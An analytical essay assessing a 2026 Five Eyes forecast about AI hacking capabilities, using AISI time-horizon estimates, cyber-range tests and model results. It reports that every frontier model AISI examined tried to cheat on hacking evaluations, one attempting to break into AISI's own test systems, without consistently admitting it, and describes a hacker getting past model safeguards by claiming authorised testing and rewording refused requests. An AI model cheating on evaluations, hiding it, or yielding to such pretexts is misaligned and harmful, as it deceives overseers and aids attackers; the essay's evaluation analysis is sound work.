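The word "anticipated" suggests that the forecast meant successors, because people do not normally anticipate something that has already happened. By 22 June, Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview had been public for 11 weeks, so anyone in the AI or security industries who followed the news would already have included them in their "current" expectations. A model would have to do considerably better to exceed those expectations. Mythos 5 probably did not, since Anthropic described it as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat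 stronger in most cases.

A more powerful candidate, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, already existed when the statement appeared. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported on 26 June that OpenAI had been previewing the model with the US government for the past month, so US officials knew of it before the statement. OpenAI called the top version its most capable yet for cyber security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*, and limited the first release at the government's request.

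It is less clear that the signatories knew about GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes a 24 June conversation in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. That suggests some might not have done so two days after the warning. A source in the same story called the model's capability "Mythos-like", which would make it comparable to Mythos rather than a large advance on it.

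Developers' public statements were enough for the agencies to expect better models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that more capable models would arrive "in the coming months". A week earlier, it had predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months.

In the June forecast, the agencies more likely meant successors to existing models, by perhaps two to one, because they made models the subject of the sentence and put their effects in a subordinate clause. The link to GPT-5.6 in particular is no more than plausible. The forecast could also reasonably be read as describing the effects of existing models once more people could use them. This reading is strongest if "industry" meant ordinary businesses, many of which had probably never heard of Project Glasswing. It also fits NCSC New Zealand's statement that frontier models "look set to change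 the threat landscape", for which the main example was Mythos Preview, a model that already existed.

The fairest test of the capability reading is what models released after 22 June could do. For the availability reading, the test can be whether public models reach the level of Mythos Preview, and using Mythos 5 instead would make little difference.

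## What evidence supported a timeline of months?

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies cited nothing to support their forecast, but there was public evidence of fast progress, most of the strongest from AISI. By 22 June the institute had published estimates of how quickly frontier models were getting better at hacking, along with test results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. This is good evidence that the models had been improving from month to month, but much weaker evidence about what they would do next or what attackers would do with them.

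The NCSC, the British signatory's agency, knew this work. AISI explained in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, that it tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare, and that it works with the NCSC, which publishes advice to businesses. In the spring, AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* had announced a joint post by the two bodies on how defenders could use AI. It is unclear whether the other five agencies relied on AISI's figures. Any of the six may also have had secret evidence, since the NCSC drew partly on classified intelligence for its 2025 assessment of AI and cyber threats.

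### How AISI measures a time horizon

AISI expresses a model's hacking ability as a time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, devised the method, and AISI applies it to a set of small, self-contained hacking exercises. In a typical exercise, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system, then report a hidden string of letters, called a flag, to prove that it got in.

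AISI set the length of just over a third of the exercises by timing human experts at work. For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates of how long the task would take, which could be too high or too low.

The models then attempt the exercises. They generally succeed less often as the tasks get longer, so AISI can estimate the task length at which a given model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, the estimate was 16 minutes, which is how long a human expert would take, not how long the model runs. The model would solve four out of five tasks of that length, provided they resemble the ones in AISI's set. A threshold of 50% would give a longer horizon from the same results.

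AISI also stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that models read and write. This limit is low by current standards, and AISI acknowledges that it leads the institute to underestimate what the models can do. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, and because recent models succeed so often without it that their horizons cannot be calculated.

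Finally, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each point in time. The horizon on such a curve always takes the same time to double, so one number, the doubling time, describes the trend. AISI calls the curve an imperfect model and writes that it "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

### From eight months to less than five

AISI first estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, describes models that could complete tasks of less than ten minutes in early 2023 and tasks of over an hour by mid-2025, at a 50% success rate. The institute called eight months an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter. It also cautioned against reading the report as a forecast.

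In February 2026 AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, which implied progress nearly twice as fast as its November estimate did. Because the two estimates cover different periods, they are better evidence of a speed-up around the end of 2024 than of one between November and February. The November estimate goes back to early 2023, while the February estimate starts in late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The November estimate also used only experts' estimates of task length, without timing anyone. The February estimate does not depend on any single model, because the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left models out one at a time.

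In April, two ministers gave British companies a simplified version of AISI's finding in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They told business leaders that new models were becoming able to do work that had previously required rare expertise. According to techUK and Computer Weekly, the government's message was that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, down from eight. That is slightly faster than AISI's 4.7 months, which would round to five. The government also applied a finding about the length of hacking exercises to capabilities in general, but a model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as useful to a criminal.

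Other researchers got similar rates. AISI calculated from METR's data that time horizons for software engineering, a related but broader skill, had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety company that used 291 hacking tasks and help from ten professional security experts. At a 50% success threshold, Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, so the estimate depends heavily on the starting year.

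An earlier independent estimate, reported by Peters (2025) in *Extending cyber task horizons*, was also about five months. It came from work done in June 2025 across five sets of test problems. But Peters put the best models' 50% horizon at only six minutes, when AISI's figure was over an hour. Peters used different tasks and gave the models only one attempt at each, which may explain some of the tenfold gap. Researchers therefore agree fairly well on how fast the horizon is growing, despite large differences over how long it is. Their agreement on the growth rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all followed METR's method and would share its mistakes. For example, if human working time is a poor guide to what a model finds difficult, all these estimates are less reliable.

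### What a doubling time implies

The horizon after *t* months follows from a short formula:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start and *d* is the doubling time in months. A horizon that doubles every eight months grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, in a year, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 5.9-fold. In the 166 days from 22 June to 5 December 2026, or roughly 5.45 months, the horizon would grow 1.6-fold at the slower rate and 2.2-fold at the faster one.

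| Doubling time | Tasks and period behind it | Growth in 12 months | Growth from 22 June to 5 December | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Hacking, early 2023 to mid-2025 | 2.8-fold | 1.6-fold | 27 months |
| 5.7 months | Hacking, since 2024 | 4.3-fold | 1.9-fold | 19 months |
| 4.7 months | Hacking, since late 2024 | 5.9-fold | 2.2-fold | 16 months |
| 4.2 months | Software engineering, since late 2024 | 7.2-fold | 2.5-fold | 14 months |

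These calculations support the planning reading well. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a company's January assessment of what AI can do will be too low by a factor of two before the end of May, and few companies review their security assumptions that often.

The four trends give less support to a fundamental transformation within a year. None produces tenfold growth in the horizon in 12 months, which would take a doubling time of 3.6 months or less. Such growth is not the same as a tenfold saving in time or skilled labour, and a much smaller improvement could matter a great deal if it removed an attack's last remaining need for an expert. But the trends alone are not enough reason to expect the agencies' predicted transformation by June 2027.

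A doubling time also does not give a date for any particular ability. Suppose that a break-in takes a human expert ten hours, and that the best models start with a horizon of two hours. Their horizon must grow fivefold, which is about 2.3 doublings. That takes 19 months at AISI's November rate and 11 months at its February rate, so whether models can do the break-in within a year depends on which of two estimates, made three months apart, is used.

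The token limit matters even more. In early July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* put the horizon of the best models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. With a 14-hour horizon, the models in the example could already do the ten-hour break-in. A well-funded attacker would presumably exceed AISI's limit.

The limit has this effect because longer tasks use more tokens. According to AISI, a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the resulting failures may have nothing to do with skill. Models solved around 8% of AISI's hacking exercises only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. Lyptus saw the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, whose 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours with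 two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million.

Newer models gain more from a bigger token budget than older ones, so measurements made under the limit also miss some of the growth. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the same ratio applied to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months and the horizon would grow tenfold in just under ten months. This conversion is rough because AISI fitted the steeper trend to a shorter period. AISI published the comparison after the warning, but it had reported in March that modest limits understated what models could do. The agencies could therefore have known that the published rates were probably too slow.

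### What the April models did

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both of AISI's trends. The test set had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt under the same limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. The calculation depends on finding the task length at which a model starts to fail, and these models hardly failed. AISI could therefore say that they were well above the trend, but not how far above. It wrote that it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

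AISI tested models on 95 individual tasks at four levels of difficulty, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were about equal at the hardest, expert level. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average expert-level success rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The difference between the top two was within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Earlier in April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* had given Mythos Preview 73%, which is 4.4 points higher, a larger gap than the one between the two models. The change over time was bigger, since no model could complete expert-level tasks before April 2025.

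A real intruder has to combine many skills that separate exercises test one at a time, so AISI built cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. In the first, The Last Ones, the model starts inside a company's network without any passwords. It has to explore the network, find weak machines, steal login details, move through about 20 computers in four sections, and reach a protected database. AISI counts 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The second range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

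| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version (April) | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 (late April) | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 3 of 10 | No completion reported |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

No model had finished The Last Ones before Mythos Preview. The first version averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model in that test. In the industrial range, it got stuck in the office computers and never reached the control system, so its failure there is little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. Within weeks, the newer version had finished both ranges, and AISI pointed out that a company can improve a model noticeably without releasing a new one.

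Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. Three completions out of ten are statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, a range that includes every result for The Last Ones in the table. The completions do show that a model could complete a 32-step attack, at least on an undefended network. Early in 2026, the International AI Safety Report found that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences", according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. The April results did not refute that finding, because a model that fails seven times out of ten is still unreliable. But an attacker does not need a reliable model if they can try again cheaply and without being noticed.

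GPT-5.5 also came sooner than Anthropic had forecast. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI reported GPT-5.5's results about three weeks later, on 30 April. This is probably the best single piece of evidence from before June that models could exceed industry expectations, because the forecast was numerical and came from an unusually well-informed company. However, OpenAI must have been well advanced with GPT-5.5 when Anthropic made its estimate, so Anthropic misjudged what a competitor already had rather than how fast the technology would improve.

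### Where the tests fall short

The estimates are least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most for serious attacks. AISI had timed only a few people on the six tasks of eight hours or more, and other experts might have been considerably faster or slower. The 14-hour horizon from July is longer than any task in the set AISI described in May. Unless AISI had since added longer tasks, that figure is an extrapolation beyond anything a model had attempted in those exercises.

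The ranges were also easier than real companies' networks. AISI gave the models initial access, so they did not have to break in. No defenders were watching, the networks lacked defensive tools that companies often have, and the models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had been given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

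The low token limit does not necessarily offset the missing defences. The limit makes the models look less skilled than they are, but without defences the test cannot show how much that skill would help against people trying to stop an intruder. Running the same test with more tokens would not show this either.

On 21 July, a month after the warning, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its hacking tests, and every model it examined had tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked a computer that was not the target. In one case, AISI's setup error had made the task impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service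 to try to get into AISI's test systems, and set off a security alert.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI regards its figures as minimums because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

The cheating probably has little effect on the doubling times. The percentages include failed attempts to cheat, and AISI's staff read through transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result. As far as AISI knows, no cheating went undetected in the results it has reported. Cheating could produce a false upward trend only if newer models got away with it increasingly often, and AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. Reviewers may still have missed cheating they could not recognise, and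 asking the models does not help much, since their answers did not consistently disclose it.

### Evidence from real systems

One British trial went beyond simulated targets. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, released on 12 June, describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine public bodies used frontier models to search the government's own published code for flaws. The centre is a partnership between the NCSC and the science and technology ministry, so one of the signatories' agencies was directly involved.

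The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding before staff costs. Some findings were already known and covered by other protections, but others were new and serious. In one government service, an outsider could have posted a specially written comment on a proposed software change to run commands on a machine that handled such changes. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

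This is better evidence for the defensive half of the forecast than tests on any simulated network, but it also complicates the forecast. The centre found that the way a team organised the work mattered more than which model it used, and that many models slightly behind the frontier were about as good at scanning code. If so, much of the benefit to defenders was already available in June and did not depend on future models exceeding expectations. The models also flagged possible flaws much faster than staff could check them, so people had become the slow part of the process. The centre warned that a high benchmark score "does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities".

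Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, was more enthusiastic. He told a London security conference on 2 June that the government was using frontier models to discover vulnerabilities that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*).

### How officials' forecasts changed

British officials had been forecasting AI's effects on hacking for more than two years, usually over longer periods. In January 2024, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* predicted that AI would "almost certainly" make attacks more numerous and more damaging over the next two years. The NCSC's May 2025 assessment looked ahead to 2027. The agency thought that the time between a flaw's announcement and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. But it expected that in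 the near term only highly capable states would be able to make full use of AI in advanced operations.

In the assessment, the NCSC judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely in the period to 2027, but it also warned, "Technical surprise is likely." It had therefore allowed for the possibility that events would overtake its forecast, without saying which part was most at risk.

By the following spring its officials sounded much more urgent. Horne told Sky News in April that organisations needed to act with "10 times urgency" and that the time available to apply critical patches was falling from days to minutes, Manthorpe reported. Yet in the same interview he said he did not currently consider AI a national security threat, because the new models were "not finding new attacks".

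On 1 May the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent software updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. Computer Weekly reported that he expected a "forced correction" of technical debt, the flaws and shortcuts that software companies have put off fixing. He attributed the danger to AI in the hands of "sufficiently skilled and knowledgeable individuals", whereas the June statement said AI was lowering barriers for malicious actors. Both could be true if AI helps experts most and beginners a little.

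The New Zealand signatory's agency, the NCSC, had less evidence, at least in public. In its guidance of 23 April, it relied on Anthropic's own account of what Mythos Preview could do. It asked senior leaders how their organisations would cope if they had to patch more often, but did not say when they might have to.

The closest published precedent for the June sentence is in AISI's May post, where AISI wrote that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models could complete on their own "has doubled on the order of months, not years". The phrase is common, so the resemblance does not show that the agencies borrowed it. AISI was also describing how long each past doubling had taken, whereas the agencies were predicting when something would happen.

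AISI also said its evidence could not show how the pace of progress would change, when AI would reach any particular level of ability, or how well these abilities would work against defended systems in the real world. The same post still said that British organisations would have to deal with the resulting risks "in the coming months". But AISI's measurements support the agencies' forecast only if the pace is assumed to hold or increase. Forecasting a fundamental transformation of attacks also requires assuming that success on undefended networks would carry over to defended ones, which AISI had not yet tested.

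## How did outside commentators defend and criticise the claim?

Most people who defended the warning argued that powerful hacking tools would soon be available to everyone, a prediction the six agencies had not made. Critics mostly objected that the text was vague and unoriginal. Several security practitioners thought the danger had already arrived, so they considered a timeline of months too late.

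### The case for a short timeline

The simplest argument for "months" is based on CyberScoop's estimate that open-source models run six to eight months behind those of the largest AI companies. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so with that lag a free equivalent would arrive between early October and early December 2026. CyberScoop described restricted programmes such as Project Glasswing as a head start for defenders, which on this argument would last as long as the lag. But the estimate covers AI models in general, and open-source models could be further behind in hacking.

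Uren (2026), a former analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute who now writes a security newsletter, made a fuller case in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that governments could no longer keep offensive AI out of the wrong hands. His main example was a hacker who had used two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies, and whose working files had reached the security firm OALABS Research. The hacker was careless enough to edit his CV on the server he was attacking from, and he often gave the models only vague instructions, leaving them to find weaknesses and write the exploits.

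The models' safeguards hardly slowed the hacker down. He told the models that he was doing authorised security testing, and in more than 1,000 sessions GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time he reworded the request and carried on. Uren thought the hacker could now manage with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a user's own computer.

The case is good evidence that AI can make up for a lack of skill, but both models involved were closed, and Uren cited no test of Qwen on the same work. He also accepted that nobody could yet simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign. An evaluation he cited found the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 competitive with the two commercial models on structured security tasks, but weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, the abilities that made Mythos Preview unusual.

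The cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, an essay for The Guardian, that wider access would be dangerous because AI lets people break into systems without the years of learning this once took, or the professional ethics people usually absorb in that time. He expected safeguards to fail in the long run because open models will not have them, and thought that having AI companies report malicious requests would gain "a few months at best". Developers also cannot remove the dangerous knowledge, because a model needs it to find and repair flaws.

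Schneier went further than the evidence when he wrote that smaller open models, especially several working together, are "just as good as the frontier models". If that were true, there would be no lag between them. The closest thing to an example is Fugu Ultra, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that switches between publicly available models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Sakana claimed it could match Mythos. But the system relies partly on models from American companies, which could presumably cut off its access.

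Other supporters pointed to China. Andrew Garbarino, a politician rather than a technical expert, said China was months or weeks from matching American models. He said his committee had repeatedly heard this from industry leaders, who have an interest in Congress worrying about foreign competition. Unnamed officials similarly told Axios that the agencies felt urgency because Chinese and Japanese models had approached the frontier faster than intelligence agencies anticipated. This is the closest any official came to explaining the forecast. It doesn't quite fit the text, though, because rivals can catch up with the frontier without the frontier itself exceeding expectations.

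Axios supported the point by citing GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that one general leaderboard placed alongside GPT-5.5 at about a fifth of the running cost. Another leaderboard ranked it second only to Fable 5 for web development, but neither leaderboard measures hacking ability.

The public also cannot see every model. Basford Canales reported in The Guardian article *AI models capable of devastating attacks on governments and business months away* that Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre said China or others "could" be developing models as advanced as Anthropic's. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios it was "quite possible" that the Chinese privately had something very good. Shen's general point was sound, since OpenAI was already showing GPT-5.6 to US officials, but neither she nor Stamos offered evidence of a secret Chinese model.

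Security companies agreed with the warning almost unanimously, but they sell products to counter the threat it describes. Tarre (2026), in *Five Eyes AI cyber warning prompts calls for faster defence*, quoted Gareth Cox, a sales executive at Horizon3.ai, who said businesses needed continuous, autonomous testing of their defences, which his company sells. Martyn Beal of TrendAI said the agencies had warned that AI was cutting the time between vulnerability and exploitation "from years to months". The agencies had given no such figure, and Britain's NCSC had written a year earlier that the gap was already down to days.

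### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had made a much more dramatic claim before the statement appeared. He told a banking committee hearing on 11 June that Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the US military's Cyber Command. If Rudd was right, one of the statement's six signatories worked for an agency with alarming evidence that the public had not seen.

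The Economist quoted Warner on 14 June, and the remark went viral about a week later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems*. By then, social media users were claiming that an AI had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, replied that the quotation should not be taken literally, and that Mythos had surely worked alongside other tools "under very particular conditions". Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* adds that Warner was then arguing for compulsory testing of models before release, so a frightening example helped his case.

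The most reliable account is the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. An unnamed US official confirmed that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure government systems through Project Glasswing. The model identified "certain vulnerabilities" within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

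Finding some flaws is a much smaller feat than breaking into almost everything. None of these reports established whether the testers had placed Mythos inside the secure networks, which would have made its task far easier. The episode makes it likely that the NSA had first-hand evidence about Mythos and did not have to rely on Anthropic's publicity. But it is weak support for the forecast, because a test of an existing model in the spring is little evidence of how good its successors would be.

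More than 100 security experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government in a letter to lift its order against Anthropic. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons, but "not uniquely good", the Associated Press reported. Many of them used rival models in their own work, so they could compare. Their letter is evidence against treating Mythos as a unique threat, but it supports the idea that similar abilities were already spreading.

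### Thin evidence and old advice

Satter called the statement "light on details" in the Reuters report on the day of publication. One defence is that intelligence agencies cannot publish secrets and that company directors do not need a technical appendix. That justifies leaving out some of the detail, but AISI's test results were already public, and the six agencies could have cited them without revealing any secrets. Readers would then have known which models and abilities the agencies had in mind.

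Satter also noted that the agencies mostly restated core security advice. CyberScoop judged the guidance largely unchanged for decades, and Schneier traced it to a 1998 Senate hearing at which members of the hacker group L0pht said they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier still called the advice excellent, and thought only the speed of change was new.

A stronger version of this complaint is that a fundamental transformation ought to change what defenders do. Gary Barlet of Illumio told Tarre that organisations "couldn't keep up before AI" with patching and certainly would not now. He wanted them to treat a breach as inevitable. His company sells software for containing intruders, but his point does not depend on that. If AI finds flaws faster than a hospital can safely install updates, telling the hospital to patch faster will not be enough. The agencies had partly anticipated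 this by telling organisations to isolate systems and plan for breaches, but they did not say what should take lower priority when an organisation cannot do everything at once.

The Financial Times complained that the agencies' advice to companies in effect described "an arms race between targets and adversaries", and that the statement left readers guessing how Western governments were protecting their own countries, as quoted in The American Conservative's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*. The agencies' best answer to the first complaint is that attackers will use AI whether or not defenders do. The second is a fair criticism of the statement but unfair to the governments, which were doing more than it mentioned. CISA had shortened its patching deadlines, British departments had searched their own code with frontier models, and American agencies had tested Mythos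 on their own systems.

Kristen Santora of the security company Invi Grid raised a related problem in an article by ClearanceJobs, a careers site for Americans with security clearances. She thought the warning focused leaders on attackers when they should also check whether their own organisations' AI systems were secure. This was a real gap, since the agencies urged companies to adopt AI and said very little about the risks of doing so. But Santora overstated the risk when she said that every organisation using a model "inherits the exposure" once someone jailbreaks it. A jailbreak threatens a company's own systems mainly if an attacker can reach the company's copy of the model, or if the model has access to something valuable.

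### Too late, or too frightening?

The other two practitioners in the ClearanceJobs article disagreed about the tone but agreed that AI was already useful to attackers. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security and spent 15 years in the Five Eyes intelligence community, thought people still underestimated the danger. "We are horribly behind", he wrote, in understanding how quickly AI can move through a whole attack, from choosing a target to exploring a network after the break-in. He wanted the US military and intelligence agencies to recognise that their assumptions about how much warning they would get and how much effort an attack takes were going out of date. His argument is close to the planning reading of the forecast, but he applied it to the agencies themselves.

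Steven Swift, managing director of Suzu Labs, called the warning "fear-mongering". He argued that AI has no "unique, magic hack" and runs the same attacks in a different way, usually against organisations that have neglected security for years. He was partly responding to news coverage, which was the source of the phrase he quoted about taking down governments and businesses. His argument also overlooks scale, since a familiar attack can do far more harm if thousands of people can suddenly carry it out. But Swift did not reject the advice, and said that if mentioning AI persuaded organisations to fix old problems, "that's a win".

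Some readers, including the AI researcher Susan Zhang, thought a machine had written the text. The style gives some reason to suspect this, since the six agencies wrote that AI "is not a future consideration – it is already here", that old systems are "not just technical debt, they are strategic liabilities", and that the timeline "is not years, it is months". But human officials also write this way, and the spelling changes from "prioritize" on the first page to "prioritise" on the second, which suggests that the text had several editors.

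Much of the case that the agencies meant future models rests on their choice of the word "anticipated". If a chatbot chose that word and nobody gave it much thought, it is weaker evidence of what they meant. Who drafted the text does not affect whether the forecast is true, and the six officials are responsible for what they signed.

### Do the agencies deserve belief without published evidence?

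The agencies are more credible when they write that adversaries already use AI than when they predict how good the next models will be. They are well placed to observe adversaries because they investigate intrusions and share what they learn. AI companies usually know first what their next models can do, although US officials had early access to at least one model, and New Zealand's centre was assessing frontier models to inform its response, according to interest.co.nz.

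The six signatures are also weaker evidence than six independent opinions would be. The agencies described their partnership as "deep and transparent" and stressed that they share threat information. If they all relied on the same few tests, they could all be wrong for the same reason.

The agencies' incentives favour warning, because an agency faces an inquiry if it fails to foresee a disaster but mild embarrassment at most if it warns too early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives the forecast a 60% chance on the public evidence, and that the agencies would issue such a warning nine times out of ten if the forecast were right and six times out of ten if it were wrong. The warning should then raise the reader's estimate to only about 69%. Published evidence could have justified a much larger increase.

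The agencies might reply that their statement was not a forecast but, in their words, "a call to action". Judged that way, it does well, because most of its advice is worth following even if AI progress stops. A company that disconnects a forgotten server from the internet, for example, is safer either way.

But the agencies justified their urgency with an unqualified forecast, and some of their advice is expensive enough to depend on it. A factory that stops its machines to install updates every month, instead of once a year, loses money, and its directors can justify that loss only if the threat is growing quickly. They need to know whether the forecast is true. A forecast with no stated outcome or date can't be proved wrong, so it is of little help to them, however sensible the advice around it.

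If enough organisations had followed the warning's advice, attacks might have risen less than they otherwise would have, and the forecast would look wrong because the warning had worked. This also makes the attack reading hard to judge from the number of breaches alone. The capability reading does not have this problem, because patching a company's servers does not make the next frontier model worse at hacking.

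## Did AI hacking ability exceed expectations after June?

Frontier models became much better at hacking between 22 June and early December 2026, probably faster than the earlier trend implied. It is harder to say whether they exceeded "current industry expectations", because few dated forecasts from before the statement are available. The clearest sign of surprise came in December, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies brought forward their own plans to replace it.

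### What people expected in June

The research group Epoch AI published the closest thing to an outside forecast, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), 11 days before the statement. It combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and fitted a straight line to models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The line describes past scores, but anyone who extended it would not have expected models to reach Mythos Preview's April level until around November.

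Epoch AI was confident that Mythos Preview was a big advance in writing exploits, but less sure that it was a big advance in finding vulnerabilities. Companies had reported far more flaws since April, but Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for them. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked code library, had already searched it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

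AI companies had made few testable predictions about their next models' hacking ability, so the best substitute for a forecast is AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. In June, that rate implied that the time horizon would grow about 1.4-fold by 1 September.

Nobody can check that expectation directly, because by late November AISI's blog had listed no time-horizon estimate for any model released after the statement. The spring models had already completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks. An indirect check has to rely on other tests, most of which come from the companies that built the models.

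### GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1

On 1 September, OpenAI and Anthropic each published results for a new model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which predates the agencies' warning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares Claude Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5, released on 9 June. The most detailed outside results for Astra are in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security company that ran its tests in cooperation with OpenAI.

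| Test and tester | Task | Newer model | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Break the security of current, off-the-shelf software and hardware | Astra: 86 of 226 challenges | Sol: 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out a whole attack with many stages | Astra: 59% | Sol: 27% |
| Evasion exercises (Irregular) | Presumably, avoid detection | Astra: 52% | Sol: 51% |
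| Firefox 147 (Anthropic) | Turn a known crash into a full exploit | Mythos 5.1: 98.0% | Mythos 5: 88.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz, top grade (Anthropic) | Find a flaw in fully patched software and take control of the program | Mythos 5.1: 17 targets | Mythos 5: 13 |
| OSS-Fuzz, any grade (Anthropic) | Find a flaw that at least crashes the program | Mythos 5.1: 78.7% | Mythos 5: 80.0% |

FrontierCyber is the most realistic of these tests, because Irregular uses real products and plants no flaws in them. Astra solved 63% of the challenges Irregular had predicted would be easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The predictions were evidently rough, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges, Irregular's top category.

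During these tests, Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed. One affected even the latest release of a widely used database system and let an attacker who could reach the server over a network run commands on it. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

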